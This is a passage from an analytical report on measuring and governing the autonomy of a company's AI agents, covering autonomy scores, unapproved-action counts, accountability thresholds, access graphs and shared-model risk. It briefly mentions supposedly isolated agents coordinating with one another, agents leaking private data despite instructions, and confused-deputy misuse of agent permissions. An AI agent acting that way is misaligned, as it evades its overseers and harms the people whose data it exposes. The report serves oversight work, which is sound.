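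Agreement doesn't prove that a rating is correct, because two reviewers may rely on the same outdated approval form.

### A score from task records

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, replace levels with a score between 0 and 1, calculated from the tasks an agent performs. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent set for itself while breaking down a larger goal. The consultation rate is the share for which it sought information, preferences or approval from someone else, who may be a person or another system. The formula combines them:

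autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The organisation chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. Suppose a complaint gives the refund agent one task, and the agent creates four more, such as checking the order and drafting a reply. It asks the team leader about one of the five. Its initiative rate is 4/5, or 0.8, and its consultation rate is 1/5, or 0.2. With equal weights, the score is 0.8.

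The score depends on how finely the agent divides its work. If a new version splits the same complaint into ten tasks, handles nine on its own and still asks once, its score rises to 0.9, even though the team leader has as much control as before. The formula also gives a question about postage the same weight as a request to approve a large refund.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation of a supply chain. A factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another, but orders and deliveries take time. Each company pays €1 for a unit in stock and €2 for a unit it owes a customer. AI agents ran all four companies for ten simulated weeks. In each run, the researchers instructed one agent to act at one of five levels of independence, similar to those of Feng and colleagues, while the other three agents stayed at the middle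 level. They ran each combination of level and company twelve times, for 240 runs in total.

At the distributor, each 0.1 increase in the autonomy score was associated with costs about €21 lower, where the average cost was €211. At the retailer, the same increase was associated with costs about €7 higher, where the average was €157. The results for the factory and the wholesaler were too uncertain to show a relationship. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that more autonomy doesn't automatically improve performance, and that the right amount may depend on a company's position in the supply chain.

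The experiment can't show whether human oversight helped, because the simulated user approved every request. This kept the user from influencing the agents' decisions, but it also meant that asking for approval could never prevent a mistake. Most scores were high, with an average of 0.83, although the instructions ranged from full user control to full independence. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that instructions may not fully control an agent's autonomy and that their set-up had limited sensitivity. They don't give the weights they used. The agents also maintained their own task lists, so an agent that left out a task would have changed its own score.

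The consultation rate may be more useful by itself, for tracking one agent over time. If the refund agent asked for help half as often after a model update, the retailer would have a reason to investigate.

### Autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents built on the company's Claude models. Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its programming agent. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, from other companies' software built on Claude. These calls cover a wider range of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions.

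Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a rapidly growing user base and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work may explain the fall.

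The earlier rise was smooth even when new models came out, and Anthropic infers that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product may also have contributed. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues this partly by comparison with an estimate from METR, which tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs, and Anthropic cautions that the two are not directly comparable.

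Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking actions beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

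That interpretation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. The data on auto-approval cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. It classified the reasons for interruptions, and the most common was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

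Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because it also depends on speed. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and several agents working in parallel can do more work in a shorter turn. A slow test program can lengthen a turn without giving the agent more decisions to make. Auto-approval is a setting, so it measures how much autonomy the agent is configured to have, which may not match how closely the user supervises it. One user may turn it on and still watch every step, while another may approve each action by hand without reading it.

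The sample of tool calls gives a rough idea of human involvement outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic checked some of them by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Software engineering made up almost half of the calls, so the average may not apply to an agent that pays refunds.

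Anthropic's follow-up in June, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of decisions on what to do, but only 20% of decisions on how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions, with about eight when the user kept control of how the work was done and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. The study left out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. These sessions are probably the least supervised.

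The retailer can measure its refund agent more directly. The agent could pay €140 in a second, so the length of its turns is a poor measure of its autonomy. The retailer should count the refunds that the agent paid without prior approval and calculate their share of all refunds. If the agent paid 4,100 this way last quarter and staff approved another 2,700, the share was about 60%. A busy quarter can raise the number without changing the share, whereas a model that requests approval less often would raise both.

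## Combining the ratings into a portfolio profile

Averaging the agents' levels doesn't work as a way to describe the whole portfolio, as an invented example shows. A company has 200 agents, which it rates on ExxonMobil's scale of allowed autonomy: 60 at A1, 80 at A2, 50 at A3 and 10 at A4. At A4, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps. During one quarter, 20 agents move from A3 to A4, each with proper approval, and the company adds 10 new agents at A3.

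### Why the average level misleads

The mean level barely moves:

before: (60 × 1 + 80 × 2 + 50 × 3 + 10 × 4) / 200 = 2.05

after: (60 × 1 + 80 × 2 + 40 × 3 + 30 × 4) / 210 = 2.19

Meanwhile the number of A4 agents has tripled, from 10 to 30. The median is no better, since it stays at A2 throughout.

The levels are ranks, so a comparison of their averages depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The scale puts A4 above A3 and A3 above A2 without specifying by how much. If the company numbers the levels 1 to 4, a pair of agents at A1 and A4 averages 2.5 and a pair both at A3 averages 3, so the second pair looks more autonomous. Numbering the levels 1, 2, 3 and 10 would keep the same order, but the first pair would then average 5.5 and look more autonomous than the second.

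The mean also falls when a company adds harmless agents. If the company had added 29 A1 agents in the same quarter, perhaps to format spreadsheets, the mean would have ended just below 2.05 even though the number of A4 agents had tripled.

Summary figures can also hide extremes in real usage data. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the median turn length stayed stable while the longest turns grew longer, and the company warns that its reassuring overall figures "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

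*The CASE Framework* avoids ordinary averages for a related reason. Its index scores how well an organisation governs its agents in four areas: single agents, groups of agents, human supervision and daily operations. An ordinary average would let excellent deployment software make up for weak supervision, so the framework gives the weakest area most of the weight. The index measures the quality of governance, not autonomy, but the same objection applies to averaging autonomy ratings, because sixty harmless agents at A1 don't make an A4 agent any safer.

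### Five separate measures

A portfolio profile can avoid these problems by keeping several measures separate. The five below were devised for this kind of review and are not established practice.

The first is a table of agents by level and by severity of possible harm. Severity means the worst harm an agent could plausibly cause with its current permissions before anyone stopped it. The company might count a loss below €10,000 as low, one of up to €1 million as moderate, and any larger loss or an injury as severe. An arrow in the table shows a change during the quarter.

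| Level | Low | Moderate | Severe | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 45 | 12 | 3 | 60 |
| A2 | 50 | 22 | 8 | 80 |
| A3 | 30 → 26 | 16 → 13 | 4 → 1 | 50 → 40 |
| A4 | 8 → 19 | 2 → 8 | 0 → 3 | 10 → 30 |

The most important change is in the bottom row, where the number of the company's A4 agents that could cause severe harm rose from zero to three. Reviewers can look up those three by name, which they couldn't do from an average.

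Multiplying level by severity and adding up the results would be a mistake, because different kinds of agents can get the same score. An A4 agent with low severity would score 4 × 1 = 4, and an A2 agent with moderate severity would score 2 × 2 = 4, although the first acts alone on small matters and the second advises people on larger ones.

In practice, more autonomous actions are not always riskier. Anthropic had its Claude model score groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automated checks of a system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, and it treats the scores as useful only for comparison.

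The second measure is the number of consequential actions that agents took without prior approval:

V = Σ aᵢ(1 − hᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the number of consequential actions agent i took in the quarter, and hᵢ is the share of them that a person approved first. The symbol Σ means the results for all agents are added together. Last quarter, a person first approved 2,700 of the 6,800 consequential actions taken by the retailer's refund agent, so its h was about 0.40 and it adds 4,100 to V.

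V measures exercised autonomy, so unlike the levels, it changes with volume. It doesn't count permissions that an agent has but didn't use, which is one reason to keep the table of levels beside it. An agent without usable logs adds nothing to the sum, however busy it was, so a company with 30 such agents should report V as a minimum and state how many agents V excludes.

The share h should count an approval only if a person gave it before the action and could have refused that action individually. Looser definitions give much higher figures. Anthropic's 73% for human involvement in tool calls, for example, includes some cases where the conversation only contained something a person had written. That figure ranged from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so reviewers should measure h for each agent. A single company-wide estimate would probably overstate h for the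 agents with the hardest work.

The third measure is the share of unapproved actions that are irreversible, reported with the number of such actions. If Anthropic's figure of 0.8% applied to a company whose V rose from 50,000 to 150,000, the number of irreversible actions would rise from 400 to 1,200 while the share stayed the same.

Companies have to decide what counts as reversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and by that standard most of what a customer service agent does is irreversible. Zheng and colleagues describe a harder case at ExxonMobil, a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They call its repairs reversible but warn that an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it or lower data quality without anyone noticing. The company can undo the repair, but perhaps not a decision someone has already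 made using the bad data. A practical rule would be to count an action as reversible only if staff can undo it and its main effects within the time they normally take to notice a mistake.

The fourth measure is the share of V that comes from the ten most active agents. When this share is high, reviewers can examine most of the unapproved activity by looking at those ten agents. Otherwise the activity is more spread out, and they will need to sample.

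The fifth is the change in V since last quarter, split into new agents, raised levels and greater use. New agents contribute all of their unapproved actions, and retired agents appear as a reduction. For an agent present in both quarters, reviewers can separate the effect of fewer approvals from the effect of more work. If u is the unapproved share, 1 − h, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for last quarter and this one, then:

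change = (u₁ − u₀) × (a₀ + a₁)/2 + (a₁ − a₀) × (u₀ + u₁)/2

The first part of the formula is the change due to fewer approvals, and the second is the change due to greater use. Suppose the retailer raises its refund agent's limit to €80. In the next quarter the agent handles 8,000 refunds, 6,000 of them without approval. The unapproved share rises from about 60% to 75%, and the agent's contribution to V rises by 1,900. The formula attributes about 1,090 of that 1,900 to fewer approvals and 810 to greater use.

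The refund agent's level didn't change when its limit rose, so the category of raised levels should include raised limits. If the unapproved share goes up and nobody has raised a level or a limit, a new model may be the cause.

### The 200 agents in full

Suppose each A4 agent takes 5,000 unapproved consequential actions in a full quarter and all other agents take none. Before the upgrade, the 20 upgraded agents did the same amount of work, but a person approved every action. Suppose also that 2% of the original A4 agents' actions are irreversible, compared with 5% for the upgraded agents.

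| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean level | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Agents at A4 | 10 | 30 |
| Agents at A4 that could cause severe harm | 0 | 3 |
| V, at the rate for a full quarter | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Irreversible actions within V | 1,000 (2%) | 6,000 (4%) |
| Share of V from the ten most active agents | 100% | 33% |
| Change in V from new agents | – | 0 |
| Change in V from raised levels | – | +100,000 |
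| Change in V from greater use | – | 0 |

If the company has set a limit of 100,000 for V, ten upgrades bring it exactly to the limit, and the eleventh takes it to 105,000. The eleventh request has the same form as the ten before it and adds the same 5,000 actions. It even looks smaller in relative terms, since it raises V by 5% and the first raised it by 10%. An approver needs a running total to see that it breaks the limit.

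The company's logs would lag behind this. If the 20 upgrades were spread evenly over the quarter, the upgraded agents would have spent an average of about half the quarter at A4. The logs would show roughly 100,000 unapproved actions, just at the limit, although the portfolio's current rate was already 150,000 a quarter. The profile should therefore give both the number of actions in the quarter and the current rate.

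It is also generous to assume that A3 agents take no unapproved actions, since the ExxonMobil scale permits some. If each A3 agent took 500 unapproved actions a quarter, V would start at 75,000 and end at 170,000. Each upgrade would add 4,500, and the sixth would take V over the limit.

A rise in V doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because the agents may make very few mistakes. But a company that controls only the error rate can miss the effect of scale. *The CASE Framework* proposes an error budget, which is the number of errors an organisation will tolerate among a given number of decisions. If the company accepts one error in 1,000 decisions, its budget is 50 errors when V is 50,000 and 150 when V is 150,000, so its agents could meet the same target in both quarters and still make three times as many mistakes.

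### How the measures can be gamed or misread

In the example, the share due to the ten most active agents falls from 100% to 33% because 20 others have joined them, although the original ten are just as active as before. The fall could easily be misread as a healthy reduction in dependence on a few agents.

The same share is easy to manipulate. If the company split each of its 30 A4 agents into five smaller agents with 1,000 unapproved actions each, V would still be 150,000, but the ten most active agents would account for less than 7% of it. Splitting can also help agents stay under per-agent limits.

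Rating each agent in a system separately can understate the system's level. ExxonMobil's data-repair system has a supervising agent and several specialist agents. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialist C3 for capability, which would allow it A3 at most. They rate the whole system C4 because it can take a request to "find and fix data gaps" and divide it into finding the gaps, diagnosing the cause and starting a repair. A reviewer who rated only the specialists would conclude that nothing in the system could qualify for A4. A portfolio profile can also rate whole systems if the register records which system each agent belongs to. The profile should then list the ten most active systems instead of the ten most active agents.

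Other changes can improve a measure without reducing autonomy:

| Change | What improves | Where reviewers can still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding many simple agents | Mean level | The number of agents at each level |
| Lowering permissions on the last day of the quarter and restoring them the next | The table of levels | V, and the record of permission changes |
| Putting 500 price changes into one file upload | V | The number of records changed |
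| Approving 300 refunds with one click | h, and therefore V | The number of separate decisions people made |
| Calling an action reversible because an "undo" command exists | Share of irreversible actions | The share of attempted reversals that worked |
| Turning off an agent's logs | V | The number of agents without usable records |

The unit of counting can unintentionally distort V. Anthropic points out that its sample overrepresents work with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. A company that counts tool calls will have the same problem. It should instead count the things that changed, such as refunds, prices or user accounts, and use the same rule every quarter.

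V also gives every action the same weight, which creates a bad incentive. If a manager has to reduce the refund agent's contribution by 2,000, the easiest way is to have staff click to approve 2,000 refunds of €5. Requiring approval for the 230 refunds above €50 would limit losses more but reduce V by only 230. Reporting V separately for each severity class, with the amount of money involved, makes such a choice harder to hide.

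A high h can be as misleading as a low one. If a person approves every request, as the simulated user did for Trumpler and colleagues, h doesn't show whether anyone would stop a bad action. Recording the share of requests that people refuse would help a little, but a low refusal rate can also mean the agent's proposals are good.

Trumpler and colleagues measure autonomy for each task so that organisations can combine the results for agents, teams or whole systems. The combined figure can hide changes in individual agents. Suppose one agent takes 1,000 actions with 90% approved, and another takes 9,000 with 10% approved. Next quarter the first takes 9,000 with 80% approved, and the second takes 1,000 with 5% approved. The approved share has fallen for each agent but risen from 18% to about 73% for the two together, because most of the work has moved to the more closely supervised agent. V,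 here the number of unapproved actions, has fallen from 8,200 to 2,750, which is an improvement. But a reviewer who saw only the totals would miss that supervision of both agents had loosened.

### Four parts of autonomy in one formula

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) take a more formal approach. They look for the point at which agents become so autonomous that nobody can fairly divide responsibility for an outcome among the people and agents who caused it. They first give each agent a profile with four parts, each scored from 0 to 1.

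| Part | What it measures | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic autonomy | How independent the agent's beliefs are of its supervisor's | 1 minus the share of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that knowing the supervisor's beliefs would remove |
| Executive autonomy | How often the agent acts outside what the supervisor would approve | 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses an action from the approved set |
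| Evaluative autonomy | How far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's | The distance between the values they place on outcomes, divided by the largest possible distance |
| Social autonomy | How often the agent contacts other agents on its own initiative | Self-initiated messages / (self-initiated + human-directed messages + 1) |

Executive autonomy differs from 1 − h because it does not depend on whether anyone actually approves the agent's actions. The approved set contains every action that the supervisor would choose with a probability above a low threshold, which is 5% if there are ten possible actions. An agent that acted alone all day but chose only actions in this set would score 0 for executive autonomy, even though its h would also be 0 and every consequential action would count towards V.

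Tibebu and Shemtaga take a weighted average of the four parts. They call this aggregate autonomy, but it describes a single agent. In their clinic example, an AI model that diagnoses patients scores 0.85, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70. With weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, its aggregate autonomy is 0.605.

A separate Collective Autonomy Index applies to groups of agents. It multiplies each agent's aggregate autonomy by a number that reflects how many others the agent influences directly, then takes the mean. The clinic's three AI agents have an index of 0.376. The index has the same weakness as the mean level. If the clinic added a fourth agent that influenced no others, that agent would count as 0 and the index would fall to 0.282, even though the other three had not changed.

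### The accountability threshold

Neither the weighted sum nor the collective index enters the paper's main theorem. The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. In the clinic, the diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which makes recommendations to a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome of such a loop:

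1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility.
2. Nobody's share can be greater than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
3. At least one participant must bear more than a trivial share.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

The proof then asks how well anyone in the loop could foresee the result. For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply executive by epistemic autonomy. The product represents the part of the agent's behaviour that comes from its own decisions and also rests on beliefs that others can't see. They take the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops and call it L here for short. They argue that no participant can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − L. With |C| participants in the smallest loop, the shares can add up to at most |C| × (1 − L). If that is less than 1, the second and fourth conditions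 conflict, which happens when:

L > 1 − 1/|C|

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three, and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The clinic, with L = 0.175, is well below the threshold for a loop of three. A second invented case, a trading firm with ten people and eight AI agents, is close to it at 0.621. If the firm's agents became more independent and L reached 0.70, the shares could add up to only 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, and nobody could take responsibility for the remaining 10%.

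If no loop contains both people and AI agents, the theorem doesn't apply at any level of autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of officials who review everything their AI systems produce but give the systems no feedback in the same round of decisions.

The result depends on three main assumptions. First, each agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human intentions and following its own policy, and its executive autonomy is the proportion that follows its own policy. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that small departures from this assumption make little difference, and they offer a weaker condition for systems that don't fit it. Second, a participant can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if its actions affect that outcome. Third, effects weaken as they travel around a loop, so the participants settle into a single stable pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't cover loops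 in which reactions grow, as in a panic, which may be the kind that most worries a company. The model also keeps the connections between participants fixed during each analysis.

One step in the proof seems to need more support. If an outcome happens 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the agents' beliefs can expect it with 95% confidence. Yet in a loop where L is 0.9, the theorem would cap that person's foresight at 10%. A related inequality in the appendix includes how often the outcome normally occurs, but the main limit leaves it out.

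Tibebu and Shemtaga's tests don't settle this. They generated 3,000 synthetic systems, each with five people and five AI agents connected at random. Unassigned responsibility appeared in every system that was above the threshold and had a mixed loop, and in no system below the threshold. But they calculated the unassigned part as 1 − |C| × (1 − L), which is positive exactly when L is above the threshold, so any correctly written program would have produced this result. They acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency and that nobody has yet estimated these profiles for agents in real use.

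### What a reviewer can use

A company can't yet calculate L reliably, because it would need to estimate how an agent's beliefs relate to its supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that an error of up to δ in each part of the profile can produce an error of up to 2δ in L. The trading firm is 0.046 below its threshold, so errors of 0.023 in each part could leave it unclear whether the firm is below the threshold. Their paper also gives two values for the firm's collective index, 0.694 in the main text and 0.7925 in the appendix. This discrepancy doesn't affect the threshold, which uses only L and the size of the loop.

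A result below the threshold doesn't guarantee a fair division either. The theorem sets an upper limit on how much the participants could foresee, but they may foresee less. To prove that a fair division exists below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga also have to require that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome sum to at least 1. If each of the three participants in the clinic's loop could foresee an outcome with a probability of only 0.2, their shares could total no more than 0.6, even though the clinic is far below the threshold.

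The division may also be useless to a company, because it can assign shares of responsibility to the AI agents. In the clinic's loop, an equal division would assign one third of the responsibility to the physician and two thirds to software, which can't compensate a patient. Most organisations make a named person answer for an agent, even for errors that person couldn't have foreseen. This rule deliberately breaks the second condition, and the theorem doesn't show that the rule fails. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to laws that can hold several parties jointly liable for the same harm.

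The threshold would be easy to game. Since L is the lowest product in any mixed loop, adding one obedient agent that only forwards messages could bring L close to 0. It would also lengthen the loop, which raises the threshold. But it would not make the other agents less independent or help the physician understand them better.

A reviewer can still use the paper, without calculating anything, to look for places where people and agents react to each other's decisions. At the retailer, a team leader reviews large refunds. If the agent adjusts later proposals based on which ones she rejects, and she relies on its summaries to decide, the two form a loop. The reviewer can list such loops beside the profile, name the person who is responsible for each, and ask whether that person can predict what the loop will do. V can't reveal these loops because it adds up agents' actions as if each agent worked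 alone.

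## How agents change one another's reach and risk

V also can't show that two agents with modest permissions could together export customer records, or that thirty reliable agents could all fail on the same day. A portfolio profile therefore also needs to record how agents are linked and what they have in common.

### Effective access

An agent's effective access is everything it can reach directly or through other agents, tools and accounts. A reviewer can find it by drawing a graph with a point for every agent, tool and account, and an arrow from each one to any other it can use or give work to. The table shows four invented agents at the retailer.

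| Agent | Direct access | Can pass work to | What the links add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Read customer records, issue credits | Newsletter | Send email outside the company |
| Newsletter | Send email outside the company | Nobody | Nothing |
| Analytics | Read customer records, write to a shared folder | Supplier, through the folder | Upload files to suppliers' websites, send email outside the company |
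| Supplier | Read the shared folder, upload files to suppliers' websites | Newsletter | Send email outside the company |

The loyalty agent can't send email and the newsletter agent can't read customer records, but together they can export those records if the loyalty agent copies them into a request to the newsletter agent. The analytics agent sends no requests, but its files can still leave the company because the supplier agent acts on whatever it finds in the shared folder. Reid and colleagues count a shared file system, like a message, as a link between agents.

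In symbols, the effective access of agent a is:

E(a) = D(a) ∪ D(b₁) ∪ D(b₂) ∪ …

D(a) is the list of what agent a can access directly, and b₁, b₂ and so on are all the agents it can reach through any number of handoffs. The symbol ∪ means that the lists are combined. For the analytics agent, b₁ is the supplier agent and b₂ is the newsletter agent.

An agent can also gain access to data through another agent's replies. If the newsletter agent could ask the loyalty agent for a customer's details and get an answer, it would have access to the records even though it can't open the database. An agent that can start new agents has access to whatever permissions it can give them.

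The search for dangerous combinations has four steps:

1. List the combinations that no single agent should have, such as reading customer records and sending email outside the company, or creating a supplier and paying it. Organisations already separate such duties among their staff.
2. Start from each agent in turn, follow every arrow, and note all the permissions along the way.
3. Flag any agent whose effective access contains a forbidden combination, and record the path.
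4. Test the path with a dummy record. Then cut the link, narrow it, or ask someone with the authority to approve the combination.

A portfolio of 200 agents has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible groups of three, too many to check by hand. Software needs just 200 searches, one starting from each agent, because it follows only the links that exist.

Three researchers at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander warn that individually valid permissions can combine into unauthorised chains of action (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, 2026). They recommend a graph that records delegation and messages between agents, as well as the data, tools and models the agents share.

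Such a graph shows what permissions make possible, so some of its paths may never work in practice. It also leaves out links that nobody knows about. In August 2026 METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and coordinated with one another.

### Narrowing authority at each handoff

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own permissions to carry out a request that the requester had no authority to make. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents particularly susceptible to this, because developers don't generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

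Each handoff should pass on only the permissions needed for the task, and never more than the sender holds. Software should also recheck authority at every privileged action, since someone may have withdrawn permission after the task began.

Suppose the loyalty agent has to remind 500 customers that their points are about to expire. Without narrowing, the newsletter agent can send any text to any address on the loyalty agent's behalf. With narrowing, the loyalty agent has the right to request only points reminders. That right and each request made under it cover one approved template and the addresses of those 500 customers, allow no attachments, and expire after an hour. The email service checks each message against these limits before sending it.

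This closes most of the export route, but an agent could still put other data in the template's space for the customer's name. Instructions to keep data private offer limited protection. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. A stronger control is to give agents placeholders, such as "customer 4711, first name", and have separate software fill in the real values after checking that the recipient may see them.

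### A composed system at ExxonMobil

Linking agents can also increase what they can do. Zheng and colleagues rate ExxonMobil's system for repairing drilling data C4, although each of its four specialist agents is only C3. One specialist checks data quality, one reads job logs, and two look for gaps in different data. Each usually reasons for only three or four steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains of reasoning. The system is rated higher because it chains the specialists' work towards a larger goal, which the company's C3 advice system for oil and gas fields doesn't do.

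ExxonMobil limits the system to A3, so a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can intervene or reverse them. Zheng and colleagues warn that, besides the risk of corrupted data, an unsupervised repair job could waste computing power. Because engineers can check the system's output against an independent record and undo its repairs, Zheng and colleagues didn't restrict it to giving advice.

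The company has also added software that limits how often the agents can repeat a loop, keeps a log that nobody can alter, and passes the user's identity through the supervising agent to each tool. Passing on the user's identity should also help against confused deputies, because a tool can check what the user is allowed to do instead of trusting the agent that called it.

A composed system can need a new rating even if none of its agents has changed. If the retailer let its refund, loyalty and delivery agents plan compensation together, the three might qualify for a higher capability rating than any of them has individually. A new handoff should therefore trigger a fresh assessment of the whole system.

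### Failures that arise between agents

Besides the overload of human reviewers, Reid and colleagues describe several failures that can occur when one organisation controls every agent. The table lists the main ones, with some of the controls they suggest.

| Failure | How it happens | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Miscommunication | An agent misreads a request or guesses missing information | Fixed fields for handoffs, instructions to ask when something is missing |
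| Cascading error | An agent accepts another's mistake as valid input | Checks at each handoff, a check of the final result against the original task, a way to restore an earlier state |
| False consensus | Agents agree on a wrong answer because they share blind spots or follow the majority | Different models and instructions, votes that hide other agents' answers |
| Drift | Agents gradually adopt one another's false facts or changed meanings | Regular checks against outside sources, labels that show where each file came from |
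| Context leakage | An agent reveals one person's data while working for another | A separate working memory for each person and task, inspection of outgoing messages |
| Confused deputy | An agent carries out a request that the sender had no authority to make | Narrower permissions at each handoff, a new check before each privileged action |
| Orphaned agents | A supervising agent stops, but the agents it started keep running | Shutdown signals that reach all of them, time limits, caps on their number |
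| Untraceable outcome | Nobody can establish which agent caused a result or on whose behalf | A log of the whole chain, a separate identity for each running agent, a named owner |

Reid and colleagues give an example of miscommunication between agents. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text without mentioning the departure city or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the contractor is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

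Such failures appear to be common when agents work together. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributes about one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination. They also cite a study of a system with separate agents for planning, carrying out and criticising work. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure in that system, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the mistakes they received. Adding a critic may therefore help less than improving the initial plan.

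The controls have limits. Using models from several companies didn't stop a false belief from spreading among the AI Village agents that spent four days looking for an invented contact list, even though people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. Reviewers can't always identify a culprit from logs, because some harm results from many individually reasonable actions.

Reid and colleagues recommend looking for these problems before deployment by running the whole system in a test environment and introducing faults, such as a corrupted message or an unavailable agent. Such tests are expensive because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Companies rarely publish the subtler failures they discover internally, so little data exists on how often each type occurs. A reviewer can use the table as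 a checklist for the links in the graph, but the table doesn't rank the failures by likelihood.

### Failures with a shared cause

Agents can fail together even if they aren't linked. Suppose 30 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a quarter. The expected number of failures is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 a quarter, whether or not the failures have a common cause, but the chance of many failures in the same quarter depends on whether they do.

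| | All failures independent | One-tenth of the risk shared | One shared flaw causes all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per quarter | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 26% | 24% | 1% |
| Five or more failures | Once in 86,000 quarters | Once in about 1,000 quarters | Once in 100 quarters |

If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly k of them follows the binomial formula, where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from 30:

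P(k) = C(30, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99³⁰⁻ᵏ

The results for k = 5 to 30 add up to about 0.0000116, or once in 86,000 quarters. If a single flaw causes every failure, all 30 agents fail together once in 100 quarters, or once in 25 years.

The middle column assumes that a flaw with a 0.1% chance of appearing would disable all 30 agents, and that the rest of each agent's 1% risk is independent. Sharing one-tenth of the risk in this way makes five or more failures in a quarter about 86 times as likely as they would be if all the risk were independent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) splits the risk in a similar way for three agents that vote on an answer.

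A shared flaw can also make a portfolio look safer than it is. If one flaw causes every failure, the company has an 82% chance of seeing no failures in five years, compared with about 0.2% if failures are independent. A clean five-year record is therefore weak evidence against a shared flaw.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how much capital is needed to cover agents' recoverable losses at a 99% confidence level. One agent alone needs $2,245. With 256 independent agents, the requirement falls to $153 each, because their bad periods seldom coincide. If all 256 share a base model, it is $782 each, about five times as much. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions, but they show why a company shouldn't count on more agents to spread its risk if they all depend on the same thing.

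### A concentration index for base models

The base model is the trained language model that an agent runs on, and many agents in a portfolio may share one. Competition authorities measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The same formula can measure a portfolio's dependence on a few base models, although this use of it is a construction for the review, not established practice:

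H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is the share of agents that run on one base model. Suppose 18 of the 30 agents use model A, nine use model B and three use model C. Then H = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. 1/H is about 2.2, so the portfolio is about as concentrated as one split equally among 2.2 models. If every agent used the same model, H would be 1.

Reviewers should also calculate the index from each model's share of V, because a few agents may do most of the unapproved work. If the three agents on model C account for 70% of V, those on A for 20% and those on B for 10%, H rises to 0.54.

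The basic index assumes that different models have nothing in common. A reviewer can correct for this by giving each pair of models a similarity score c between 0 and 1:

H* = Σ sᵢsⱼcᵢⱼ

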